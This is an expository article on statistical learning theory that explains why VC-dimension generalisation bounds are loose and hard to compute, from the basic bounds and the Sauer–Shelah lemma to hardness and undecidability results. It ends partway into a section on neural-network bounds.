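# Why VC-dimension bounds are loose and hard to compute for realistic models, and the attempts to tighten them

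## The VC dimension and the guarantee built on it

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a collection of classifiers is. It comes from statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule fitted to a sample of data will also work on data from outside the sample. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that if there are enough training examples relative to the dimension, error on new data cannot exceed error on the training data by much. For simple classifiers, such as straight lines, this guarantee is pessimistic but usable. For large neural networks, the guaranteed limit on the error rate is usually above 100%, and nobody knows the exact dimension of most such networks.

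### One hypothesis, then finitely many

A learner receives n training examples, each a pair (x, y), where x is an input such as a medical image and y is a label, 0 or 1. The examples are independent draws from one probability distribution, which the learner does not know. The learner outputs a hypothesis h, a function that gives every possible input a label. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of all functions the learner could output, such as every straight line in the plane or every setting of a network's weights.

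*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of two error rates. The true error of h is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from the source. The training error, which the paper calls "empirical error", is the share of the n training examples that h mislabels. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. A learner can calculate the training error but cannot directly observe the true error, so a guarantee about the true error requires a bound on the gap.

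Suppose somebody fixes h before seeing any data. Each example is then an independent trial that h either passes or fails, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance of a misleading average:

P(gap > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. The bound does not depend on h, so it is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a rule that always answers "0".

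This is also the guarantee behind a held-out test set. An engineer trains the model without the test examples, so for those examples it is a hypothesis fixed in advance, and n is the number of test examples. The guarantee does not apply to the training error, because the learner chose h using the training examples. A lookup table that memorises the training set and answers "0" everywhere else has a training error of zero (assuming no input appears with two labels), but its true error can be anything.

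If H contains only finitely many hypotheses, the remedy is to demand that none of them mislead. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). With |H| hypotheses the failure probability is therefore at most |H| · exp(−2nε²), and the gap is at most

√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

for every hypothesis in H at once. Whichever one the learner picks, and however it picks, the limit applies. Training error that is close to true error across the whole class in this way is what theorists call uniform convergence. The price is only logarithmic: an engineer who compares 1,000 models on the same 10,000 test examples has to widen the margin from 0.012 to about 0.022.

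### Shattering and the dimension

The plane contains infinitely many lines, so ln|H| is infinite and the finite-class bound is useless. But most of those lines are duplicates on a given sample, because moving a line without crossing a data point changes no label. The relevant measure of the class's size is therefore the number of different labellings it can produce on a finite set of points.

A class shatters a set of k points if it can produce all 2^k labellings of them. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every size. Finding one shattered set of k points proves that d is at least k, but proving that d is at most k requires showing that the class shatters no set of k + 1 points.

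The class of intervals on the number line, where each interval gives label 1 to the points inside it, has VC dimension 2. An interval can cover both, neither, or either one of two points, so the class shatters them. It can't shatter three points, because no interval covers the outer two and misses the middle one. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) shows this along with many other examples. By the same reasoning, unions of up to s intervals have dimension 2s.

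Straight lines in the plane, with points labelled 1 on one side and 0 on the other, have d = 3. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be shattered. A line can pass outside the triangle, giving all three the same label, or separate any one corner from the other two. Since either side can be labelled 1, this produces all eight labellings. Three points in a row cannot be shattered, but one shattered triple is enough. No set of four points can be shattered. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on a segment between two of them, no line can label it 0 and the others 1, because the side containing the outer points also contains everything between them. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and no line can label one pair of opposite corners 1 and the other pair 0, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to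 lie on both sides of the line. More generally, a flat boundary in k dimensions splits the space into two half-spaces, and the class of half-spaces has d = k + 1.

In these examples the dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, or nearly so (a line has two numbers for its position, plus the choice of side). That is a coincidence of simple classes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give a counterexample with a single parameter θ, a thresholded sine wave: label x with 1 if sin(θx) is positive and with 0 otherwise. This class has infinite dimension. Their hint for the proof uses binary digits, but decimal ones make the trick easier to see. Take the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, as many as desired. To produce the labels y₁, y₂, y₃, ..., choose

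θ = π · (1 + the sum of 10^i over every i with yᵢ = 0)

For the labels 1, 0, 1 this gives θ = 101π. At x = 0.1 the angle is 10.1π, which is five full turns plus 0.1π, so the sine is positive. At 0.01 the angle is 1.01π and the sine is negative. At 0.001 the angle is 0.101π and the sine is positive again. In general, at the j-th point, larger powers of ten add whole turns and smaller ones add too small a fraction of a half-turn to change the sign, so the j-th term alone decides it. Because θ can have any number of digits, this single parameter can encode the labels of any number of points.

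The number of parameters can also overstate the dimension. The rule "x is at least a + b" has two parameters but dimension 1. The number of hypotheses is not a reliable substitute either. A finite class has d ≤ log₂|H|, since shattering d points takes 2^d different hypotheses, but d can be far smaller. A million thresholds on a line, for example, still have dimension 1. Blumer and colleagues show how this affects sample size for linear rules on k yes-or-no inputs. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) such rules, so a bound based on counting them requires a number of examples that grows with k². Their dimension is at most k + 1, so a bound based on dimension grows only linearly with k.

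### How fast the number of labellings grows

The growth function m(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on n points. It equals 2^n as long as n is at most d. The surprise is what happens afterwards. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved that there is no middle ground: either m(n) is 2^n for every n, or a fixed power of n (plus 1) bounds it for good. The modern form is the Sauer–Shelah lemma:

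m(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d) ≤ n^d + 1

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. The 1971 paper has the exponent d + 1 where the sharper lemma has d. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published the lemma in 1972, for reasons that had nothing to do with learning. According to *Understanding Machine Learning*, Micha Perles, who had proved it with Shelah, later forgot this and proved it again when a colleague asked him.

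Intervals meet the limit exactly. An interval selects either a run of consecutive points or no points, and n points have n(n + 1)/2 such runs, so intervals produce n(n + 1)/2 + 1 labellings. For 20 points, that is 211 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings.

*Understanding Machine Learning* derives the lemma from a stronger claim, that a class producing N labellings on a finite set of points shatters at least N subsets of that set, counting the empty subset. The proof is by induction on the number of points. Remove one point, c, and let A be the number of labellings the class produces on the remaining points and B the number of those that occur with both labels for c. Then N = A + B. By the induction hypothesis, the class shatters at least A subsets of the remaining points. The induction hypothesis also applies to the subclass that produces only the B labellings, so this subclass shatters at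 least B subsets of the remaining points. Each of these stays shattered when c is added, because each of the B labellings occurs with both labels for c. The enlarged subsets contain c and the first A do not, so the class shatters at least A + B = N different subsets. Since it shatters no subset with more than d points, N cannot exceed the number of subsets with d points or fewer, which is the sum in the lemma.

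### The ghost sample

We cannot simply replace |H| with m(n) in the finite-class bound, because two hypotheses can agree on every training example and still have different true errors. The true error depends on the whole input space, where H still contains infinitely many distinct hypotheses.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted a way around this by July 1966, announced their results in a short note in 1968, and published the proofs in 1971. They wrote about the frequencies of events; in learning theory, the event is "h makes a mistake". The Georgia Tech course notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* set out the argument in three steps.

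The proof starts with a second, imaginary sample of n examples from the same source, called the ghost sample. Suppose some hypothesis has a training error more than ε away from its true error. The ghost sample played no part in selecting that hypothesis, so if n is at least 2/ε², the hypothesis's error on the ghost sample is within ε/2 of its true error with probability at least one half. When this happens, its errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The probability that any hypothesis in the class has a gap larger than ε between training and true error is therefore at most twice the probability that some hypothesis has errors on the two samples that differ by more than ε/2. This second event involves only how the hypotheses behave on 2n points, not their true errors.

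The proof next treats the 2n points as fixed and chooses at random which half is the training sample. This doesn't change any probabilities, because all the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. On 2n fixed points the class has at most m(2n) different labellings, and hypotheses with the same labelling make the same mistakes on both halves. The union bound therefore covers at most m(2n) cases instead of infinitely many.

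What remains is a question about a single labelling: if a fixed set of mistakes is scattered among 2n points, how likely is a random split to put many more of them in one half than in the other? A version of Hoeffding's inequality for draws without replacement gives at most 2 · exp(−nε²/8) for a difference above ε/2. Multiplying the three factors together yields the theorem,

P(some hypothesis in H has |gap| > ε) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · exp(−nε²/8)

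and solving for ε after inserting the Sauer–Shelah lemma yields an explicit VC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has a gap of at most

√((8/n) · ln(4((2n)^d + 1)/δ))

The logarithm turns (2n)^d into roughly d · ln(2n), so the gap shrinks like √(d · ln(n)/n). If d is finite, the gap goes to zero as n grows. This holds for any source, as long as the draws are independent, and for any algorithm that chooses the hypothesis.

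### Finite dimension and learnability

Leslie Valiant's notion of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning defines precisely when a class is learnable. Some algorithm, given a sample whose size depends only on ε and δ, must with probability at least 1 − δ output a hypothesis whose true error is within ε of the best in the class. The same sample size must work for every source of data. Blumer and colleagues proved that, when some hypothesis in the class is perfect, the class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite (leaving aside trivial classes and some technical conditions). The equivalence also holds without a perfect hypothesis, where finite VC dimension is equivalent to uniform convergence too. These results apply to two-label classification, and *Understanding Machine Learning* points to other learning problems where a learner can succeed although uniform convergence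 fails.

The ghost-sample bound proves one half of the equivalence, and the other half has a short proof. Suppose the class shatters d points and the source draws uniformly from them. Then n examples reveal at most n of the d labels, and every labelling of the unseen points is still possible. Averaged over those labellings, the learner does no better than random guessing on the unseen points, so its average error is at least (d − n)/(2d), which is 25% when n is half of d. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters sets of every size, so no sample size is large enough for all sources.

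The number of examples needed when d is finite depends on whether the class contains a perfect hypothesis. If it does, the number is of order d/ε. A hypothesis with true error above ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn), so some multiple of 1/ε examples is enough to expose it. Without a perfect hypothesis, the learner must distinguish an error rate of, say, 20% from one of 20% + ε. Chance fluctuations in an observed rate are of order 1/√n, so the number of examples needed rises to order d/ε². Noisy labels are one cause of this increase, but Ben-David and colleagues cite an earlier result that when two hypotheses in a class can disagree on infinitely many inputs, as two half-spaces can, the 1/ε² remains even if every input has one definite label.

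These rates are known up to constant factors. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) showed that any algorithm needs at least order d/ε examples. The classical upper bound for a learner that picks any hypothesis with zero training error had an extra factor of ln(1/ε). *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed this factor by using a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. Learners that must output a member of H cannot avoid the extra factor in general.

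The upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed grow at almost the same rate, but their constants differ widely. Blumer and colleagues give an explicit number of examples that is sufficient for any learner that reaches zero training error: the larger of (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε). For d = 11, ε = 0.01 and 99% confidence, that is about 91,000 examples. The explicit lower bounds that Hanneke collects give about 460 for the same case, which is smaller by a factor of about 200.

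### A worked example, and the meaning of "vacuous"

For half-spaces in 10 dimensions, d = 11. With n = 10,000 examples, the number of labellings of 2n points is at most about 20,000^11, or 2 × 10^47, far fewer than the 2^20,000 conceivable ones. The natural logarithm of 2 × 10^47 is 108.9. For 95% confidence, adding ln(4/0.05), which is 4.4, and multiplying by 8/10,000 gives 0.0907, whose square root is about 0.30. A linear rule with 5% training error therefore has a guaranteed true error of no more than 35%. If the same rule had 5% error on 10,000 held-out examples, the bound on its true error would be 6.2%.

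About a factor of four of that difference comes from the ghost-sample argument, which weakens the exponent from 2nε² to nε²/8. Slides from Georgia Tech preview a hoped-for bound that replaces |H| with the growth function in the finite-class formula, which would give a gap of about 0.07. The remaining factor of six, from 0.012 to 0.07, comes from requiring the bound to hold for every half-space at once. Using the tighter form of the Sauer–Shelah lemma, (2en/d)^d labellings on 2n points, only lowers the gap from 0.30 to 0.28. The crude finite-class bound does better here. A computer that stores the 11 coefficients as 32-bit numbers can represent at most 2^352 half-spaces, and the union bound over them gives 0.11.

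The VC bound tightens slowly with more data. Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about 15.5 million examples, compared with 15,000 for a single fixed hypothesis.

With little data, the bound is useless. For 600 examples the formula gives a gap of 1.05, but a classifier's true error can never exceed 1. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but adds nothing to what was already known. For an error rate, the trivial limit is 100%; for other losses, the bound is usually compared with the score of random guessing. A classifier with a vacuous bound may still generalise very well. A looser proof of the same theorem can also make the bound vacuous. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves uniform convergence by a shorter route that leaves δ in the denominator, and notes that the result is not the tightest possible. For the 10,000 examples above, it gives a gap of 1.93.

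A linear rule on a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 weights, one per pixel, and a constant, which gives it a VC dimension of 785. Its VC bound stays above 100% until the training set reaches about 75,000 images, or about 34,000 with the tighter count of labellings.

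## Why exact VC dimensions are hard to find

The hard part of proving that a class has VC dimension exactly d is usually showing that it shatters no set of d + 1 points, because the proof must cover every set of that size. Mathematicians have done this by hand for a few geometric classes. A computer can find the dimension if the points and hypotheses fit in a finite table, but the running time soon becomes impractical as the table grows, and there is good evidence that no algorithm avoids this. Most classes used in practice, including neural networks, are defined by programs rather than tables. The problem is even harder for these classes, and when they are infinite, no algorithm can always tell whether the dimension is finite.

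### Simple shapes

These are some of the classes whose exact VC dimension is known. In each, a point gets label 1 if it lies in the shape and 0 otherwise.

| Class | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Half-spaces in k dimensions | k + 1 |
| Balls in k dimensions | k + 1 |
| Axis-parallel boxes in k dimensions | 2k |
| Ellipsoids in k dimensions | (k² + 3k)/2 |
| Unions of up to s intervals on the number line | 2s |
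| Unions of up to s half-planes | 2s + 1 |
| Unions of two lines in the plane | 5 |
| Unions of three lines in the plane | 9 |

Radon's theorem extends the upper-bound argument for lines in the plane to half-spaces in any number of dimensions. Any k + 2 points in k dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex sets containing each group) overlap, so no half-space can contain all of one group and none of the other.

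Axis-aligned boxes in k dimensions have VC dimension 2k. They shatter the 2k points at distance 1 from the origin along the axes, in both directions, because moving one of a box's 2k faces in or out excludes or includes exactly one of the points. They cannot shatter any set of 2k + 1 points. For each of the 2k axis directions, pick a point that lies furthest in that direction. This selects at most 2k points, so at least one remains, and any box containing the selected points also contains the remaining ones.

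The VC dimension of ellipsoids is harder to find. In *VC dimension of ellipsoids*, Akama and Irie (2011) replaced each point's k coordinates with a longer list: the coordinates, their squares, and their pairwise products. This list has k + k + k(k − 1)/2 = (k² + 3k)/2 entries. An ellipsoid's boundary satisfies a quadratic equation in the original coordinates, which is linear in the entries of the longer list, so every ellipsoid becomes a half-space in the larger space. This already shows that the VC dimension is at most (k² + 3k)/2 + 1.

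To remove the extra 1, Akama and Irie used the fact that not every quadratic equation describes an ellipsoid. The half-spaces that come from ellipsoids all face partly in one common direction, say downwards. Suppose they could shatter a set with the one extra point. Projecting the points along that direction removes one dimension, so Radon's theorem splits them into two groups whose convex hulls both meet some vertical line, one at height z and the other at height z′. Shattering requires a downward-facing half-space that contains only the first group, which means z is below z′, and another that contains only the second, which means z′ is below z. These cannot both be true, so the extra point is impossible. The VC dimension is therefore 5 for ellipses in the plane and 308,504 for ellipsoids in the 784 dimensions of a small image.

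Ellipsoids are the regions where a bell-shaped (Gaussian) probability density exceeds some threshold. For mixtures of s Gaussians, Akama and Irie proved only that the VC dimension is at least s times that for a single Gaussian.

Small changes to a definition can change the VC dimension or make its exact value unknown. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (Do, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers sometimes misquote Richard Dudley's 1979 result for balls in k dimensions as k + 2 instead of k + 1. Dudley used an index one larger than the modern VC dimension, which probably added to the confusion. The value is k + 2 if the classifier may also give label 1 to the outside of the ball. It is also k + 2 on the surface of a sphere, where balls are caps and the outside of a cap is another cap. If distance is the sum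 of the coordinate differences instead of straight-line length, the exact value is unknown. Do and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of these balls grows at least as fast as about 5k/3 and at most in proportion to k · ln(k), although each ball still has only k + 1 parameters. For some other ways of measuring distance in three or more dimensions, the VC dimension is infinite.

### Unions of shapes

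Combining just two or three simple shapes makes exact values much harder to prove. The class of lines, where each line gives label 1 only to the points on it, has dimension 2. This is because a line can pass through both, either or neither of two points, but no line contains exactly two of three collinear points, or all three points if they are not collinear. *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* (Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead, 2025) gives the exact dimensions for combinations of two and three lines.

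Two lines can shatter some sets of five points, but no set of six. They cannot shatter a set with four points in a row, because to pick out three of the four, one line would have to pass through two of them and would then hit the fourth. So if two lines could shatter six points, the six would have to lie in two rows of three for two lines to cover them all. To pick out one full row and two points of the other, one line must pass through two points of the full row, so it is that row's line. The other line must then cover the remaining two points, and it also hits the third point in their row. Five points work whenever two lines cover them all and no four are in a row.

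For three lines, a similar argument shows that no five points of a shattered set can lie on one line. If three lines covered a shattered set of ten points, one of them would therefore contain exactly four. Any selection that includes all four must use that line, so the other two lines would have to shatter the remaining six points, which is impossible. So the dimension is at most 9. This proof is short, but Eleftheriou and colleagues needed many pages of case analysis to show that some set of nine points is shattered, even though the class is simple to describe. They also classified all the shattered sets of nine points, which come in exactly five types.

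Blumer and colleagues gave an upper bound for unions in general. A class with dimension d can produce up to m(n) labellings of n points. The labelling produced by a union of s members depends only on those members' labellings, so such unions produce at most m(n)^s labellings. Shattering n points requires 2^n labellings, so n is at most s · log₂ m(n). Since log₂ m(n) grows only like d · log₂(n/d), this limits n to the order of d · s · log s. A simple count of parameters would suggest d · s, without the logarithm.

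For three decades, it was an open question whether the logarithmic factor in the bound for unions of s half-spaces is necessary. It is not necessary in the plane, where the VC dimension is exactly 2s + 1, or in three dimensions, where it is at most 4s. Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018), in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension*, proved that it is necessary in four or more dimensions. They started from a known arrangement of boxes in which, for any chosen subfamily, a small number of points can hit every other box while missing the chosen ones. They then turned each box into a point and each point into a half-space, so that a point lies in a box exactly when the new half-space contains the new point. A union of few half-spaces can therefore pick out any subset of a large set of points.

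Several papers in learning theory had assumed the bound without the logarithm, as had some results on coresets (small weighted samples that stand in for a large dataset). The VC dimension of a union of s half-spaces in four or more dimensions is still known only up to a constant factor, growing as k · s · log s. Such a union is also one of the simplest neural networks, with s threshold units that each test one linear inequality and a final unit that outputs 1 if any of them does.

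### Searching a finite table

If there are finitely many points and finitely many hypotheses, which this literature calls concepts, a table of 0s and 1s with one row per point and one column per concept describes the class completely. A computer can then search the table for the largest shattered set.

The VC dimension of a finite class is at most log₂ of the number of concepts, so a search for the largest shattered set can ignore sets larger than that. With 1,000 points and 1,000 concepts, log₂ 1,000 is just under 10, so a shattered set has at most 9 points. Checking one set of 9 points is easy, because a program only has to read the nine rows and test whether all 512 labellings occur. But there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ such sets, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 84,000 years.

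For a table with N rows and N columns, there are about N^(log₂ N) sets to check, so the running time is quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of N, but far more slowly than the 2^N needed to check every set of points, which is about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 points.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, though finding them may take a search. For the VC dimension, a solution is a list of at most log₂ N points, each of which takes about log₂ N bits to name, so the whole list takes only 90 bits in the example with a table of a million entries. *Complexity of Computing Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* showed early on that solutions are this short by translating the problem into logical conditions on only about (log N)² yes-or-no variables. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis then defined a class called LogNP for problems with such short solutions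 and proved the VC dimension complete for it, meaning that a fast algorithm for the dimension would give a fast algorithm for every problem in LogNP. Most researchers believe that LogNP lies strictly between the quickly solvable problems and NP.

More precise results depend on unproved conjectures about 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no variables. One of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, no algorithm for computing the VC dimension can improve on a running time of N^(log N) by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

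An approximate answer would be nearly as useful as an exact one, since the VC dimension determines the necessary number of training examples only up to a constant factor. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017) showed that approximating the VC dimension within any fixed factor below 2 still takes almost N^(log N) steps for a table of size N, assuming a version of ETH that also covers randomised algorithms. The proof encodes a hard constraint problem as a table. It divides the problem's v variables into roughly √v groups, and each point in the table represents one assignment of values to one group. The table then has size N of about 2^√v, so 2^v steps on the original problem correspond to N^(log N) steps on the table. The concepts act as random tests of whether the assignments are consistent. Shattering a set takes exponentially many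 concepts, so an inconsistent set of assignments would have to pass exponentially many tests to be shattered, and it almost certainly fails.

Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, went much further. He showed that, under either of two conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows more slowly than log N. This is as bad as it could be, because always answering "1" is wrong by a factor of at most log₂ N. The first conjecture, Gap-ETH, extends ETH to the task of distinguishing lists of conditions that can all be met from lists in which at least a fixed share must fail. The second, the Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis, is that no algorithm much faster than N^(log N) can detect a large, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random network. Under ETH alone, he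 ruled out a slightly smaller factor.

His proof is simpler than the earlier one. If a class shatters r points, it must contain 2^(r/2) concepts that label every point in the first half 1, one for each labelling of the second half. The table therefore contains a block of 1s with r/2 rows and 2^(r/2) columns. Conversely, if a table contains a large block of 1s, changing each entry to 0 with probability one half turns the block into random labellings, which very probably shatter a set of about half as many points as the block has rows. Estimating the dimension is thus at least as hard as finding such blocks, a problem for which researchers have long failed to find good algorithms.

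### Tables with special structure

These results describe the hardest tables of each size. Foucaud, Mc Inerney and colleagues (2025), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension*, asked which features of a table make the search easier. Earlier work had shown that a small dimension is not enough. Under a standard conjecture, the power of N in the time needed just to decide whether the dimension reaches r must rise with r. Having few points does not help much either. If a table has p points and far more concepts, a program can try all 2^p sets of points, and Foucaud and colleagues proved that, assuming ETH, no algorithm can reduce the exponent by more than a constant factor.

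Some other features do make the computation easier. Some concept must label every point in a shattered set 1, so if no concept labels more than D points 1, a program needs to check only the subsets of each concept's points, at most 2^D per concept. If no point is labeled 1 by more than a fixed number of concepts, an algorithm can find a shattered set that is at most one point smaller than the largest. And if the network that links points to the concepts that label them 1 has small treewidth, meaning that it is close to a tree, the running time is proportional to the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the treewidth.

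Computing an exact VC dimension can be far easier on real data than in the worst case. *Practical Computation of Graph VC-Dimension* (Coudert, Csikós and colleagues, 2024) computes exact dimensions for real networks, such as protein interactions and web links, where each concept is a node together with its neighbours. All the networks had dimensions between 3 and 8. The largest, a map of internet connections with 1.7 million nodes, has dimension 8. To confirm this, a naive program would have to rule out about 3 × 10⁵⁰ sets of nine nodes, but the paper's program finished in 35 minutes. It builds each set one node at a time and discards those that cannot grow into a shattered set of the target size r. A set of i nodes can do so only if each labelling of its nodes comes from at least 2^(r−i) concepts, and in real networks most candidates soon fail this test.

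### Classes described by a program

A neural network is specified by a short program or circuit that takes a setting of the weights and an input, and outputs a label. A table of these labels, with a row for each input and a column for each setting of the weights, would be too large to write out. Even for black-and-white images of 784 pixels, it would need 2^784 rows, and for a network with W weights stored in 32 bits each, 2^(32W) columns. Given only the program or circuit, even deciding whether the VC dimension is 0 is NP-hard, because it amounts to searching for an input on which two settings of the weights disagree.

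The question whether the dimension is at least r has three layers:

- *there exist* r inputs such that
- *for every* labelling of those inputs
- *there exists* a setting of the weights that produces it.

With a table, a program can handle the last two layers by reading through the columns. With a circuit there are exponentially many columns, and each layer needs its own search. Schaefer (1999) proved in *Deciding the Vapnik-Červonenkis dimension is Σ₃ᵖ-complete* that deciding the VC dimension of a circuit is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks problems by how many alternating layers of "there exists" and "for all" they contain, and NP, with a single "there exists", is the first level. No general shortcut can remove a layer unless the hierarchy collapses. Reducing the problem to an ordinary NP search would collapse the hierarchy to its first level,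 which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

*On the Complexity of Approximating the VC Dimension* (Mossel and Umans, 2002) shows that approximating the dimension within any factor below 2 is as hard as computing it exactly, but that a factor of exactly 2 is easier. The easier case can be settled by an exchange between a checker and an all-powerful but untrustworthy adviser. The adviser claims that the dimension is at least r and names r inputs. The checker picks one labelling of them at random and asks for weights that produce it. If the claim is true, the adviser can always answer. If the dimension is below r/2, the Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that the class produces at most half of the labellings, so the adviser fails at least half the time, and a few repetitions expose the false claim. The random choice replaces the middle layer of the exact problem, "for every labelling".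 Problems that such an exchange can settle form a class called AM, which is probably not much larger than NP. Mossel and Umans also proved that far cruder approximations, within a factor of N^(1−ε) for a problem of size N, are still as hard as any problem in AM.

### When the class is infinite

If there are finitely many inputs and hypotheses, an exhaustive search will eventually find the VC dimension. This is no longer guaranteed when the inputs are all the natural numbers and a program lists infinitely many hypotheses. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether the VC dimension of its class is finite. Because a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, no algorithm can decide learnability either.

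The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. It starts with the class of all labellings of the natural numbers that contain finitely many 1s, which has infinite dimension. For a given program M, it keeps only the labellings that give each number i the label 0 if M stops within i steps. If M runs for ever, this removes no labellings and the dimension stays infinite. If M stops, only finitely many numbers can still be labelled 1, so the dimension is finite. An algorithm that could recognise finite dimension would therefore solve the halting problem.

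Caro's second construction replaces the program with a system of axioms. Each number encodes a pair of theorems, and its label can be 0 or 1 if the two contradict each other but must be 0 otherwise. If the axioms are consistent, the class contains only the function that always outputs 0, and its dimension is 0. If they are inconsistent, the dimension is infinite. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if the axioms are consistent and include arithmetic, the class is learnable, but this cannot be proved from them.

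Undecidable problems also come in degrees, according to how many alternating layers of "there exists" and "for all" range over infinitely many possibilities. The halting problem has one layer: there exists a step at which the program stops. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) expresses finite VC dimension in the same way, as the statement that there exists a number r such that, for all sets of r inputs, there is some labelling that no hypothesis produces. The search over labellings is finite because r inputs have only 2^r of them, so the "for all" over input sets and the "for all" over hypotheses merge into one layer. This leaves "there exists, for all", the level called Σ₂. The paper gives a proof, which goes back to Schaefer, that deciding whether the dimension is finite is complete for this level, so even a machine that could solve the halting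 problem could not decide it.

In *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, Calvert (2018) obtained a result one level higher, at Σ₃. The two results do not conflict, because they concern different kinds of input. Sterkenburg's inputs are whole numbers, and a hypothesis is a program that labels each one after finitely many steps. Calvert's inputs are infinite sequences of bits, which can represent real numbers, and his concepts are closed sets of such sequences, such as half-planes that include their edge. Finitely many digits are enough to establish that a point lies outside the half-plane, but if it lies exactly on the edge, no finite number of digits can rule out that it is slightly outside. Determining a single label may therefore require checking infinitely many digits, which adds the extra level.

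### What this implies for one network

Each of these theorems concerns a procedure that must work for every table, circuit or program. The dimension of one fixed architecture is a single number, which the theorems don't make unknowable, and a formula for a whole family of architectures may well exist. Similarly, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) derives exact values of the Littlestone dimension, a relative of the VC dimension that counts a learner's mistakes when examples arrive one at a time. The Littlestone dimension is just as hard to compute for general tables, but the paper notes that the hardness results don't address "closed forms for structured families such as intervals".

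The exact VC dimension of an ordinary network is computable in principle. If the network has W weights of 32 bits, its dimension is at most 32W, and an exhaustive search would find the exact value. With real-valued weights the search is infinite, but another method works for many networks, including those built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For these networks, "the dimension is at least r" can be written as a sentence about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, and Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every such sentence. These networks also have a proven upper limit on their dimension, so only finitely many values of r need checking.

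*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the exact complexity of this real-number version as an open problem. The problem has the same three layers as the circuit version, with real numbers in the first and last. However, *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) describes it as unlikely to be complete for the corresponding level, because the middle layer ranges over finitely many labellings rather than real numbers.

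The worst-case results imply that nobody should expect a fast general program that takes the description of an architecture and returns its dimension, or even a good estimate. Direct methods are impractical even for small networks. To decide whether a network with 10 inputs and 100 weights shatters some set of 20 points, a program must look for the 20 points together with a separate setting of the weights for each of the 2²⁰ labellings. That is a system with about 105 million unknown real numbers, and the known general methods take time exponential in the number of unknowns. Even for one given set of 40 inputs, confirming that a network shatters it by listing a weight setting for each labelling would take about 1.1 trillion settings. Researchers therefore prove lower bounds for networks by designing weights by hand, and upper bounds by counting arguments. Experiments can at best estimate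 where the dimension lies between the two.

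## Bounds on the VC dimension of neural networks and transformers

The upper and lower bounds on the largest possible VC dimension of networks of threshold or ReLU units differ by at most a constant factor for almost every combination of numbers of weights and layers. But the upper bounds are much larger than the lower bounds for networks that use exponentials, including ordinary transformers.

### Cutting up the space of weights

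A network passes its input through L layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies an activation function such as the ReLU. The number of weights, W, includes these constants. As a classifier, the network outputs 1 if its final number is positive and 0 otherwise.

Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, fix n inputs and treat the weights as the unknowns. A tiny network from Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, shows how this works. It has one input, x, and two ReLU units, and its output is

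w₃ · ReLU(w₁x) + w₄ · ReLU(w₂x)

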